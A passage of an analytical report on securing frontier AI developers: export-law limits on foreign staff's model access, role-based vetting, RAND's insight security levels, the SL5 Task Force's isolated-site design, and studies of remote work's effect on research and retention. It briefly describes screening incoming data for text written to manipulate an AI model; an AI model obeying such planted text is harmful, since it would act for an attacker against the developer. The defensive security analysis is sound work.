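It is uncertain whether the June letter was lawful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item could reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

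Mayer Brown finds problems with the use of both powers. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter identified no such item. The second power concerns named countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person worldwide, including Canadians. The firm does accept that the models' reported ability to find software flaws gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

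The most important dispute for remote work is whether using a model counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. But the June letter treated access through an interface as a release. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think the department already had that power.

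Keeping the weights on a guarded server and giving staff only an interface is a common security measure that makes theft much harder. If the letter's reading is right, the developer would still need a licence for each foreign employee who uses the interface. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's powers. Because the department has withdrawn the restrictions, a court may never decide the point.

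A published threshold would be easier to plan for than letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use a temporary category in its control list. Before hiring people and assigning them to projects, every developer would then know which capabilities require a licence.

### Whether to restrict foreign staff

Some officials want to go further than temporary orders. Mint reports that several members of the Trump administration see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials also considered barring foreign employees of American developers from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of a June executive order because the industry objected.

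This position has a serious argument behind it. China has laws that require cooperation, a well-resourced intelligence service and control over employees' relatives who still live there. A developer can't remove any of these, and it may never learn that an employee has come under pressure. The officials have not published any figure for how often Chinese employees of AI developers leak secrets, or how that compares with other staff.

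Just Security argues for judging people by role and conduct, largely because the field depends on foreign researchers. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 had been born or educated abroad. Another study found that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures show that the field relies on immigration, but they overstate how many people a ban on foreign researchers would affect, because many of the 70% are now citizens or permanent residents and the conference authors were not sampled from developers' staff.

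The US government approved 219 people to work for Anthropic under the H-1B programme for skilled workers between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Even if all of them still worked there, they would make up only about 4% of its 5,300 employees. Staff on other visas or in foreign offices would add to that share by an unknown amount.

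Restricting everyone's access might improve security more than excluding foreign staff, even if foreign staff were riskier on average. In a hypothetical company, 2,000 researchers can all read the weights, and 400 of them come from countries of concern. Each of those 400 has a 0.3% chance of being compromised in a year, and each of the others has a 0.1% chance. The threefold difference is invented, since nobody has published real rates.

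| Policy | People who can read the weights | Expected compromises a year |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2,000 | 2.8 |
| Exclude the 400 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| Choose 50 people by role, in the same proportions | 50 | 0.07 |

Excluding the 400 would shut out almost 399 honest people a year to avoid 1.2 expected compromises. Limiting access to 50 people chosen by role would cut the expected number by more than 97% without considering anyone's nationality. The real benefit would be smaller, because an adversary would then concentrate on those 50, as the LastPass attacker did on four engineers. The calculation also covers only weights. Far more than 50 people have to know a developer's research methods, so the argument about nationality is harder to avoid when protecting those methods.

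### Vetting by role

Just Security proposes three levels of checks, based on the harm a person's access could cause. The checks would be part of a technology control plan, the written procedure that defence and chip companies already use to decide who may see controlled technology.

| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government restriction lists |
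| Query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests | Review of significant foreign contacts |
| Move raw weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, review of finances and foreign influence, and continuing checks |

The review in the middle row would cover regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, and business or financial ties. Ding had such ties but denied having another job when Google asked, so a questionnaire alone would probably not have revealed them. Google would have had to compare his answers with travel and business records.

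A review of contacts can also become, in effect, a test of nationality. A Chinese-born researcher who phones their mother every Sunday has regular contact with a Chinese citizen. If reviewers treat such calls as a warning sign, they will flag nearly everyone with family in China and learn little about who is at risk. They would learn more by asking whether anyone has threatened the family or offered the family money, though the answer depends on whether the researcher trusts them.

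Employment law limits these checks at home as well as abroad. In the EU, a private employer can usually look at criminal records only if the law specifically permits it. In California, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background has to tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate.

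National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from early June, offers a possible way around this. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help. In the version Just Security favours, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation about access. The general reason for such partnerships, according to Gekker and colleagues, is that developers face state threats that no single company can handle.

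If the government helped, an employee could lose access because of a secret recommendation and have no way to correct an error. A right to have a second official review the file would reduce that risk without revealing the file's contents to the employer.

The developer has to trust the government too. Anthropic warns in its share filing that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Hindustan Times reports. The filing does not establish that the government has taken such action, but the administration had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of its models. A company in that position may hesitate to give the same government a say in which of its researchers can work.

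### China's limits on its own researchers

China appears to restrict travel by some of its AI researchers, though the evidence is limited. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report was based on a published rule, so outsiders can't tell how many people the restrictions cover or how strictly officials apply them.

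The AI Tool Briefing blog post *China Locks Down AI Talent* suggests that Beijing fears losing researchers to large American offers. It adds that travel limits keep Chinese researchers away from receptions at international conferences, where people discuss methods informally. That reasoning is plausible, but the post is weak evidence of what Chinese officials intend.

Keeping a researcher from travelling abroad makes it harder for a rival to recruit them or draw them into a revealing conversation, but it doesn't protect against a stolen password or a compromised laptop. A Chinese developer that restricts travel also misses what foreign colleagues say at the conferences its researchers can't attend.

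Travel restrictions can also affect people who work for foreign companies. In July 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended travel to China after the authorities prevented one of its managing directors from leaving. A researcher from a US developer visiting their parents in China could also be prevented from leaving, and would then be within reach of the Chinese authorities for months. The developer can't prevent that, but it can suspend the researcher's access before the flight and restore it after they return.

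## Isolated facilities where remote work is banned

RAND's two highest insight security levels limit work on protected insights to a few approved places all year round, whereas suspending a researcher's access before a trip to China restricts access by location for only a few weeks. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with developers' security staff, has drafted a design for a whole research network with the same kind of restriction and no connection to the outside world.

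### RAND's location rules at ISL4 and ISL5

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow remote access to insights only from a small set of approved, fixed offices. Each office must meet set standards for its building, network connection and monitoring. Staff may not connect while travelling or from a coworking space, even if it is technically possible to reach the company's network from there. The wording refers to office locations, so a spare room at home probably wouldn't qualify.

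ISL5 bans remote work on any task that involves access to protected insights or to the systems that administer them.

| | ISL4 | ISL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | A few approved, fixed offices | Secured company premises only |
| Conversations | Soundproofed rooms for extremely sensitive subjects | Approved secure areas for anything about protected insights |
| Travel | Restrictions and advance approval, especially for high-risk countries | Security review and senior approval for high-risk trips, or a complete ban for some roles |
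| Leaving work | Exit screening | Exit screening |
| Who may have access | Screened staff who report relationships that could expose them to pressure | Staff cleared under one country's system, or through an equivalent check |
| Home | No rule | Possibly on or next to the site |

Exit screening can include bag and clothing searches or walk-through detectors. Guards look for drives, printouts and photographs that someone is taking out without permission. A memory card the size of a fingernail is hard to find this way, and no search can find a technique that a researcher has memorised.

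The clearance rule would change a developer's workforce the most. RAND's example limits access to cleared US persons, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. RAND says only that a developer might require staff to live on site. The purpose would be to limit their unsupervised contact with outsiders and make them easier to protect.

ISL5 also puts security ahead of keeping systems running. If a server fails at 3 a.m., an engineer can't log in from home to repair it, so the developer needs qualified people on site at night.

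At ISL5, Dr Chen, the invented researcher, would need a formal procedure to find out how the ALPINE training recipe responds to different data. She doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so she sends her request through administrators who may not see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write a summary, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then bring the summary on a storage device to a handover point, and two people must be involved.

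The ISL5 ban on remote work is about the kind of building staff work in, not how far they are from the servers. A developer could in principle have a secured office in one city and its training cluster in another state.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The task force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is based on a design with several secured sites. Version 0.1, published in March, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetting programme. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

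About 100 technical specialists took part, including security engineers from leading developers. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head are among the people thanked, but this doesn't mean either company endorses the design or plans to build it.

The design is mainly for developers whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. At that point a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the models, so the design protects research software and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights.

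| Area | What it contains | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Ordinary offices and computers | No network path to protected information |
| Red Zone | Every desk and machine on the protected network | Sealed and shielded rooms, with two authorised people present |
| Weight Enclave | Servers that read the weights of protected models | One facility, approved code only, capped outbound link |

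The protected network has no connection to the internet or to the developer's ordinary systems. It may span several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues give an office in San Francisco as an example. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Red Zones follow the American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproof barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Cameras, microphones and wireless devices are banned, so all equipment is connected by cable. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. Anthropic cleared its offices in August 2026 because guards might walk out, and a developer would need more dependable guards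 than that for a Red Zone.

Shielding is necessary because computers give off faint radio signals that a nearby receiver can sometimes turn back into data. In the enclaves, the server racks must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.

A Weight Enclave is a smaller isolated network inside the larger one. It contains the machines that train protected models, run them, or examine their internal workings. Only digitally signed code that has passed testing may run there. Nobody may code interactively (type commands into a live session and see the results at once).

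Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls the software. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a transfer is too large for the limit, staff have to carry it on encrypted drives.

Incoming information is checked in a similar way. Training data, code and documents from outside are held in a separate staging area while software checks them for hidden attacks, such as text written to manipulate an AI model, and people review what it flags. Thiergart and colleagues accept that current methods can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker's material, so this is one of the weaker parts of the design.

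### Five sensitivity levels for staff

Every job in the company gets a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, depending on its access to protected models and critical systems. SenL-1 is for jobs with basic company access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the model weights. A separate document defines the levels in between.

| Level | Vetting | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
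| SenL-2 | Same form, with deeper checks | None beyond SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks again | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel, and accepting two-party authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Interviews, with all checks repeated every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

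Monitoring also increases, from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of a custodian's work in restricted systems at the highest.

Some of these duties work only if staff answer honestly. For instance, the SenL-3 limit on second jobs would not by itself have exposed Linwei Ding, who denied having a second job.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the levels as the strongest approximation of government clearance that private companies can manage, and they doubt that it is enough. The disclosure form copies the one used for US security clearances, but government investigators can check the answers against intelligence files, while a private employer can check them only against sources it may lawfully use. Lying on the government form is also a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies to an employer usually loses only the job.

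The draft suggests that the government could help by offering classified contracts, which would give some staff access to official clearances, by sharing information about individuals, and by creating new legal powers. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) argued that official clearances take too long for the AI industry. By Thiergart's informal assessment, a very high share of developers' technical staff are not US citizens, and some of them may be impossible to replace. The draft accordingly uses its own levels instead of clearances and leaves out RAND's rule that everyone must belong to one country's system.

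Checking people whose records are abroad remains a problem. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for foreign staff as unresolved, along with how to monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

Because vetting may fail, the design is also meant to limit what anyone can do alone. Two people must approve sensitive operations on weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Anyone else, even at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and everything they do is logged.

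These rules fit a server room better than a research office. Every desk on the protected network is in a Red Zone, so even a researcher who only writes code and reads scores needs either SenL-5 or an escort. If 500 researchers used the network and 50 of them were custodians, each custodian would have to escort nine colleagues all day. An escort watching nine screens would struggle to recognise harmful code, as did the Americans who copied Chinese engineers' commands into the Defense Department's systems.

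The developer could instead give all 500 people SenL-5, but it would then have to vet about 19 a week to finish in six months. It would also have 500 "custodians", most of whom don't need to handle weights. Separating permission to enter the room from permission to approve operations on the weights would be better, and a later version of the draft may do that.

### A researcher's day under the design

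In the experiment described earlier, a researcher removes one layer of a trained model to see how its answers change. This researcher might work in a Red Zone in San Francisco and hold SenL-5, while the weights are in an enclave in Texas.

The researcher leaves their phone, smartwatch and laptop outside. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who proposed similar rooms for outside auditors of AI models, note that staff at such facilities regularly search for devices left behind. Such a search might have found the recorder behind the television at OpenAI sooner.

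The researcher then enters a small entrance chamber with interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person. This chamber would have stopped the man who followed an employee through the badge reader at Anthropic in April 2026. If nobody else has arrived yet, the researcher has to wait, because no one may be in the Red Zone alone.

The researcher then writes the experiment's code at a wired workstation. The researcher can't search the web, and any new software package has to go through the staging area, so the developer would presumably keep approved copies of common tools inside. An AI model running in the enclave can help with the code through an interface. The researcher can also try the code on a smaller, less sensitive model outside the enclave, where the rules allow unreviewed code to run on confined machines.

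The real experiment needs direct access to the protected weights, so its code must be tested and signed before it enters the enclave. If the program fails on line 40, a researcher in San Francisco can't log in to the Texas enclave to correct it, and has to fix it in San Francisco and submit it again. It therefore makes sense to submit one program that removes each of the model's 100 layers in turn and continues if one test fails, rather than 100 separate programs. A second person may also have to approve the job, depending on which operations the developer treats as sensitive.

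The scores come back over the capped link within moments, since they are only a few kilobytes. They show that removing layer 37 makes the model much worse at arithmetic. To find out why, the researcher would naturally look next at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on as the model reads a text.

The activations are much larger than the scores. If each of the 100 layers produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, the total is 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a million tokens. That is as much data as the weights of a large model, and the cap exists to stop transfers of that size. The researcher therefore has to write another program that analyses the activations inside the enclave and sends out only a summary.

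A colleague at the Texas site has seen something similar, but the two can't discuss it by phone or video because the draft bans microphones, cameras and video conferencing equipment in Red Zones. They can exchange messages and documents over the protected network if both belong to the right compartment. To talk, one of them has to fly to the other's site. Government secure rooms often have specially approved telephones, so a later version of the draft could allow those too.

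Researchers can't check on their work from home, because the protected network can't send even an alert to a phone. Jobs they have already submitted keep running overnight. AI agents inside the network can study the scores and prepare further experiments, and the draft predicts that models will do much of the research this way. A failure that only a person can fix has to wait until two authorised people are in the building.

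### What still works between approved sites

The design lets a researcher work a thousand miles from the model weights, as long as both locations are in Red Zones and little data has to leave the enclave.

| Task | Possible from another approved site? |
|---|---|
| Writing code and testing it on a less sensitive model | Yes |
| Asking a protected model questions through an interface | Yes, within the cap |
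| Submitting approved code to an enclave | Yes |
| Reading scores and summaries | Yes |
| Sending messages about protected work | Yes, within a compartment |
| Discussing protected work by voice or video | No |
| Collecting full activations or copies of weights | Only on encrypted drives |
| Coding interactively with protected weights | No, and not inside the enclave either |
| Repairing or inspecting the servers | No |

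Researchers can't do any of these tasks from home, a hotel or a conference unless the code or messages involve nothing protected. The rule depends on what information a device can access, so a researcher must be in a Red Zone even to read a table of scores. They could still read published papers or experiment with a public model at home.

Developers at lower security levels could use a locked-down laptop as a compromise. Volkov and colleagues describe one with no USB port, printer or external display, and just enough software to connect to the company's research system. The user can only view the screen and type, so copying a large file is slow and error-prone. But a housemate could photograph the screen. The laptop also wouldn't satisfy the SL5 draft, because it would connect to protected information from outside a Red Zone.

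Thiergart said in 2025 that moving all the leading engineers to data centres in the desert would be extremely hard because none of them want to go. The design therefore includes a secured office in San Francisco, so that they can stay in the city, although they can no longer work from home.

### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They raise this doubt mainly about connections between enclaves, where a secure link could replace the drives, but it also applies to the San Francisco office. If an adversary broke the encryption on the office's link, the cap would still limit how much of the weights could get out. Such caps do little to protect insights, so the remote office is safer for weights than for research methods.

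It is also unclear whether developers could still train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange updates after every step, and the rule on drives would make that exchange very slow between enclaves. The drives could carry enough data, since a daily delivery of 10 terabytes averages about 0.93 gigabits a second (8 × 10^13 bits / 86,400 seconds), but the updates would arrive too late. If one training step takes ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between deliveries, and the sites' copies of the model would diverge.

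The draft suggests reinforcement learning with one exchange a day but calls the idea speculative. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Each site can generate attempts on its own, so this method may cope better with old copies of the weights. If the method doesn't work, a developer would have to fit its largest training runs into one facility and find enough electricity there.

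The draft also lets each developer's own chief security officer or site manager certify that its buildings meet the rules, whereas government agencies normally certify rooms that hold classified material. A developer with an expensive building and an urgent training run has an obvious reason to approve it, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such approval would provide meaningful assurance. Using an outside inspector would be a simple improvement, if the developer agreed to it.

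### How close developers are to this standard

No developer appears to have announced a facility like this. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 measures and some well below the rest. A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts leading companies at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, because developers don't publish their own ratings on RAND's scale.

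Rating the leading developers at SL3 may be generous, because SL3 security should withstand insiders, and Anthropic's stated standard partly excludes them from the threats it covers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to 12 months. RAND would have had less reason to write such a plan if every leading developer had already reached SL3.

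SL5 requires much more work, partly because developers can't yet buy suitable chips. The draft requires AI chips that protect the weights in their memory even from the computer they are plugged into. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that protection depends on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and makers of commercial products generally don't claim that they resist physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so developers have to ask for them long before they need them.

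Secure buildings also take a long time to prepare. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that the AI data centres now being built are not on course to withstand advanced state attackers. Shielding and sealed walls are hard to add afterwards. Builders also lack a settled standard to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't define model weights as critical data, which leaves developers to treat their sites like ordinary data centres or invent their own controls.

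OpenAI has taken some steps in the same direction. While developing its Astra model, it began introducing isolated testing environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model later found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them. These measures resemble parts of the draft, but none of them requires shielded buildings or a network cut off from the outside. An isolated testing environment is usually a restricted set of computers.

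OpenAI also planned to release Astra, and the SL5 design would make that difficult. A model on a network with no outside connections can't serve customers over the internet. To sell a protected model, a developer would have to put a copy of its weights somewhere less secure, and a thief would target that copy instead. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to earn more of their value through internal research than through sales. They may be right, but a developer that depends on income from its newest model would find it hard to delay selling it.

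Running a finished model securely looks more achievable than doing research on one securely. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a developer could use proven technology to build sites that protect running models from advanced states. These sites would rely on strict separation between systems and on data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends the sites for national security and emergency response. A finished model can run for months on the same software, whereas researchers change their code every day, so this conclusion is little evidence about whether a research network could reach the same level.

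Governments are also starting to put commercial AI systems in secure buildings. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for classified intelligence. The cloud will serve US intelligence and defence agencies, so the companies don't have to house hundreds of uncleared researchers in such a building, as an AI developer would.

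The SL5 design still consists of drafts and prototypes. MATS, a research training programme, says Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), put the draft on the agenda of a July workshop alongside RAND's SL3 standard. Sella Nevo wants the US government to do much more, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme on hardware, software, personnel and buildings so that developers could choose SL5 if it becomes strategically necessary.

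The deadline is uncertain because it depends on how fast AI improves. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, unless they change course. A developer that missed this deadline would have to either pause its most sensitive work until the buildings are ready or continue it in offices designed for SL3.

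## What the restrictions cost in research speed, hiring and retention

An isolated research site slows work every day, while the theft it is meant to prevent may never happen. In RAND's 2025 exercise, measures that would do great harm to productivity, collaboration or company culture were highly controversial. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts on both sides generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would have large drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the protection justified those drawbacks for a given company.

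Cybersecurity and intelligence specialists disagreed over shielded rooms as part of the same dispute, and each group was probably judging by the attacks it knew best. Neither group had figures for the cost, because RAND did not try to measure lost research or the damage from a particular theft. RAND compares ISL3 to what defence contractors already do and calls the measures above that "a fundamentally different mode of operation". It also expects protecting insights to disrupt work more than protecting weights, because a company can restrict access to a file of weights without restricting conversations.

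### Speed against secrecy

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense, according to NDTV. He said they put speed ahead of security, even security against America's greatest adversaries. His claim about leaders' priorities fits the account of OpenAI staff who raised security concerns before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some of whom concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and considers protecting its technology a matter of national importance.

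OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of the open culture of university research because it attracts staff and helps them come up with ideas. A researcher who isn't allowed to ask what another team is doing could spend a month on something that team has already tried.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the spread of stolen insights could erase a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. Moving faster doesn't help much against a thief with continuing access, because the thief gets the new discoveries too. But a foreign state's theft may not change a company's position against its American competitors, while slower research weakens that position immediately. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to accept a risk that its government would not. Rules that applied to every American developer would remove part of this conflict, though they would still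 slow all of them relative to foreign rivals.

A rough calculation shows why informed people can disagree about these restrictions. Suppose 2,000 people know a developer's most valuable technique, and a leak would shorten the developer's lead by six months. Restricting the technique to 50 people lowers the yearly chance of a leak but slows research. If research slows by 10%, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by more than 20 percentage points, because 20% of six months is 1.2 months.

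| Yearly chance that any one person leaks | Largest worthwhile slowdown if a leak costs six months | If a leak costs one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1.5% |

The first row uses the same invented risk as earlier examples, and the second assumes people are ten times more reliable. Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth. The number of months at stake also varies, because other developers may independently find some techniques within weeks and others only after years. An expert who expects rare leaks of techniques that give a brief advantage should reject almost any disruptive restriction, while one who expects frequent leaks of techniques that give a lasting advantage should accept a great deal of disruption.

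### Who leaves when the rules tighten

The best experiment on place of work comes from Trip.com, a Chinese travel company with about 35,000 staff. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, followed 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance for six months from August 2021. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others worked in the office all five days. Assigning people by birthday should have made the two groups otherwise alike.

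Over the six months, 7.2% of the office group resigned, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4.7 percentage points. The difference was clearest among women and non-managers, while managers resigned at about 3% in both groups. Stanford's *Hybrid work is a win-win-win for companies, workers* (2024) reports that Trip.com estimated that lower turnover saved it millions of dollars.

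Bloom and colleagues found no offsetting loss of performance. Both groups had similar reviews and promotions over the next two years, and the 653 engineers across the two groups wrote similar amounts of code. One of the three researchers worked for Trip.com, but random assignment and two years of ordinary company reviews make the result hard to dismiss.

For AI developers, the trial is good evidence about moving from three office days to five, since OpenAI asks many researchers to come in three days. Nobody in the trial worked fully remotely, so it is poor evidence about that arrangement. It also provides little evidence about discovery, because lines of code were always a crude measure of research and mean even less now that AI agents write so much of the code.

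Trip.com gave staff a new freedom, whereas a developer that tightened its rules would take one away. In *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024) studied the return-to-office orders at Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX in 2022. They used employees' online career histories to compare each company with a weighted mix of similar companies that had not ordered staff back.

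At Microsoft, which required staff to spend half their working time in the office, the share of staff below senior rank rose by about 1.7 percentage points within three months. It rose by up to 2 points at Apple, which required one day a week in the office, and by up to 5 points at SpaceX, which required all five. The comparison showed no detectable change in how many people left Microsoft, but it was too imprecise to detect a moderate change. Those who left had been there about 111 days longer, on average, than the comparison predicted.

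They also went more often to larger companies, some of them Microsoft's direct competitors. A strict rule meant to stop leaks can cause them if researchers leave because of it, since they take every insight they remember to their next employer. The three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta show how quickly an AI team can move, though nothing suggests that security rules drove them out.

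Senior staff at Amazon and Google did not leave in the same way after those companies tightened their rules in 2023. Both had recently laid off many people and other jobs were scarce, so Van Dijcke and colleagues treat that comparison with caution. AI researchers today are more like Microsoft's staff in 2022, because several rich companies want to hire them. Flexible jobs are also still common outside AI. More than a quarter of paid full workdays in the United States have been remote since 2023, according to NBER's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Innovation in Remote Work Technologies*.

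### Distance and new ideas

The effect on retention is only part of what matters, since a developer also needs its remaining staff to make discoveries. The evidence on discoveries favours offices more than the evidence on retention does, but the studies use "remote work" to mean several different things.

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied Microsoft when it sent everyone home in March 2020. Some employees had already worked remotely, so any change in their habits must have come from the pandemic or from their colleagues' absence. The researchers subtracted this change from the change among former office staff to help isolate the effect of working from home. The share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups fell by about 25%. They also made fewer new contacts and relied more on email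 and messages.

Yang and colleagues measured communication, not discoveries, so their study doesn't show whether Microsoft had fewer good ideas. Its result is awkward for both sides of the security debate because compartments are meant to reduce contact between groups. A manager who thinks remote work harms research by isolating teams should expect compartments to harm it too, even with everyone in one building. But a developer can choose which contacts a compartment cuts, whereas remote work cuts them haphazardly.

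In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), later published in *Nature*, Lin, Frey and Wu examined 20 million scientific papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications from 1976 to 2020. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the papers it built on. As the distance between team members grew from zero to more than 600 kilometres, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%.

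Much of that gap reflects differences between the teams. After Lin and colleagues allowed for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors, the share fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%. Patents showed a similarly small drop. The change in who did what was larger. In a smaller set of papers that listed each author's contribution, the same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams and 51% of the time in distant ones. Junior and senior authors were also less likely to develop an idea together in distant teams.

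"Remote" in this study means that the authors worked in different cities, so the study offers evidence about splitting a project between San Francisco and Zurich but almost none about a researcher who works from home on Fridays. Nick Bloom, who led the Trip.com trial, has called an important paper in this field "massively misunderstood", according to *Leading researcher on remote work says it improves innovation*. The finding is relevant to the isolated sites in the SL5 draft, which would let researchers in different cities exchange messages about protected work but not talk. That would probably make it even harder to develop an idea together.

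Better technology may have removed the penalty for working apart. VoxEU's *Disrupting science* describes work by Chen, Frey and Presidente, who followed research teams before and after their members moved apart. Across 60 years, a split lowered the chance of disruptive work by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 10%. The effect shrank over time and reversed after 2010, when video calls and shared documents became common. Frey worked on both studies, which disagree because they use different methods and cover different periods.

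Two studies of companies come closer to a developer's situation. In *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work*, Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2024) counted the ideas that more than 48,000 staff at HCL, an Indian IT company, submitted through an internal website. When everyone worked from home, the number of ideas held steady but clients rated fewer of them highly. When HCL moved to hybrid work, the number fell by 22%, with the largest drop in teams whose members differed widely in how often they came in.

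HCL changed its rules for the whole company at once, so other events of those years may explain part of the drop. Ideas were also rare, at about one per employee every nine years even in the office, and inventing things was not the employees' main job. Trip.com gave everyone in its hybrid group the same two home days, while HCL's staff chose their own. An AI developer could set common office days, as Trip.com did, and hold its sensitive discussions then, which might help both research and secrecy.

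In *When Working From Home Matters*, Davison estimated how working from home affected patenting by using the fact that staff returned to offices sooner in American counties with strong support for Donald Trump. More working from home had no clear effect on patents across all companies, but it reduced them at large companies, at highly innovative ones and in fast-moving fields. AI developers fit that description better than Trip.com or HCL does. The method works only if local politics affected patenting through office attendance alone, which is doubtful because the pandemic disrupted places in different ways.

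Taken at face value, these results suggest that a developer loses little by letting staff work from home a couple of days a week, but may lose more if people who need to invent something together never meet in person. The results don't measure the effects of phone bans, escorts or requiring approval before code can run. Those restrictions may do much more harm than distance does, and there seem to be no comparable studies of them.

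### Los Alamos as a test of isolation

The nearest historical example is Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the United States designed the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime programme, first wanted the scientists to be army officers. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, many of the people being recruited by the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, objected so strongly that Groves gave way. The laboratory stayed civilian, although it was inside a military post.

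Two fences surrounded the technical area. The inner one was almost three metres high, with alarms and floodlights. Everyone needed a pass. From December 1943, censors read personal letters, and security staff monitored some long-distance calls. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. These rules went further than RAND's ISL5.

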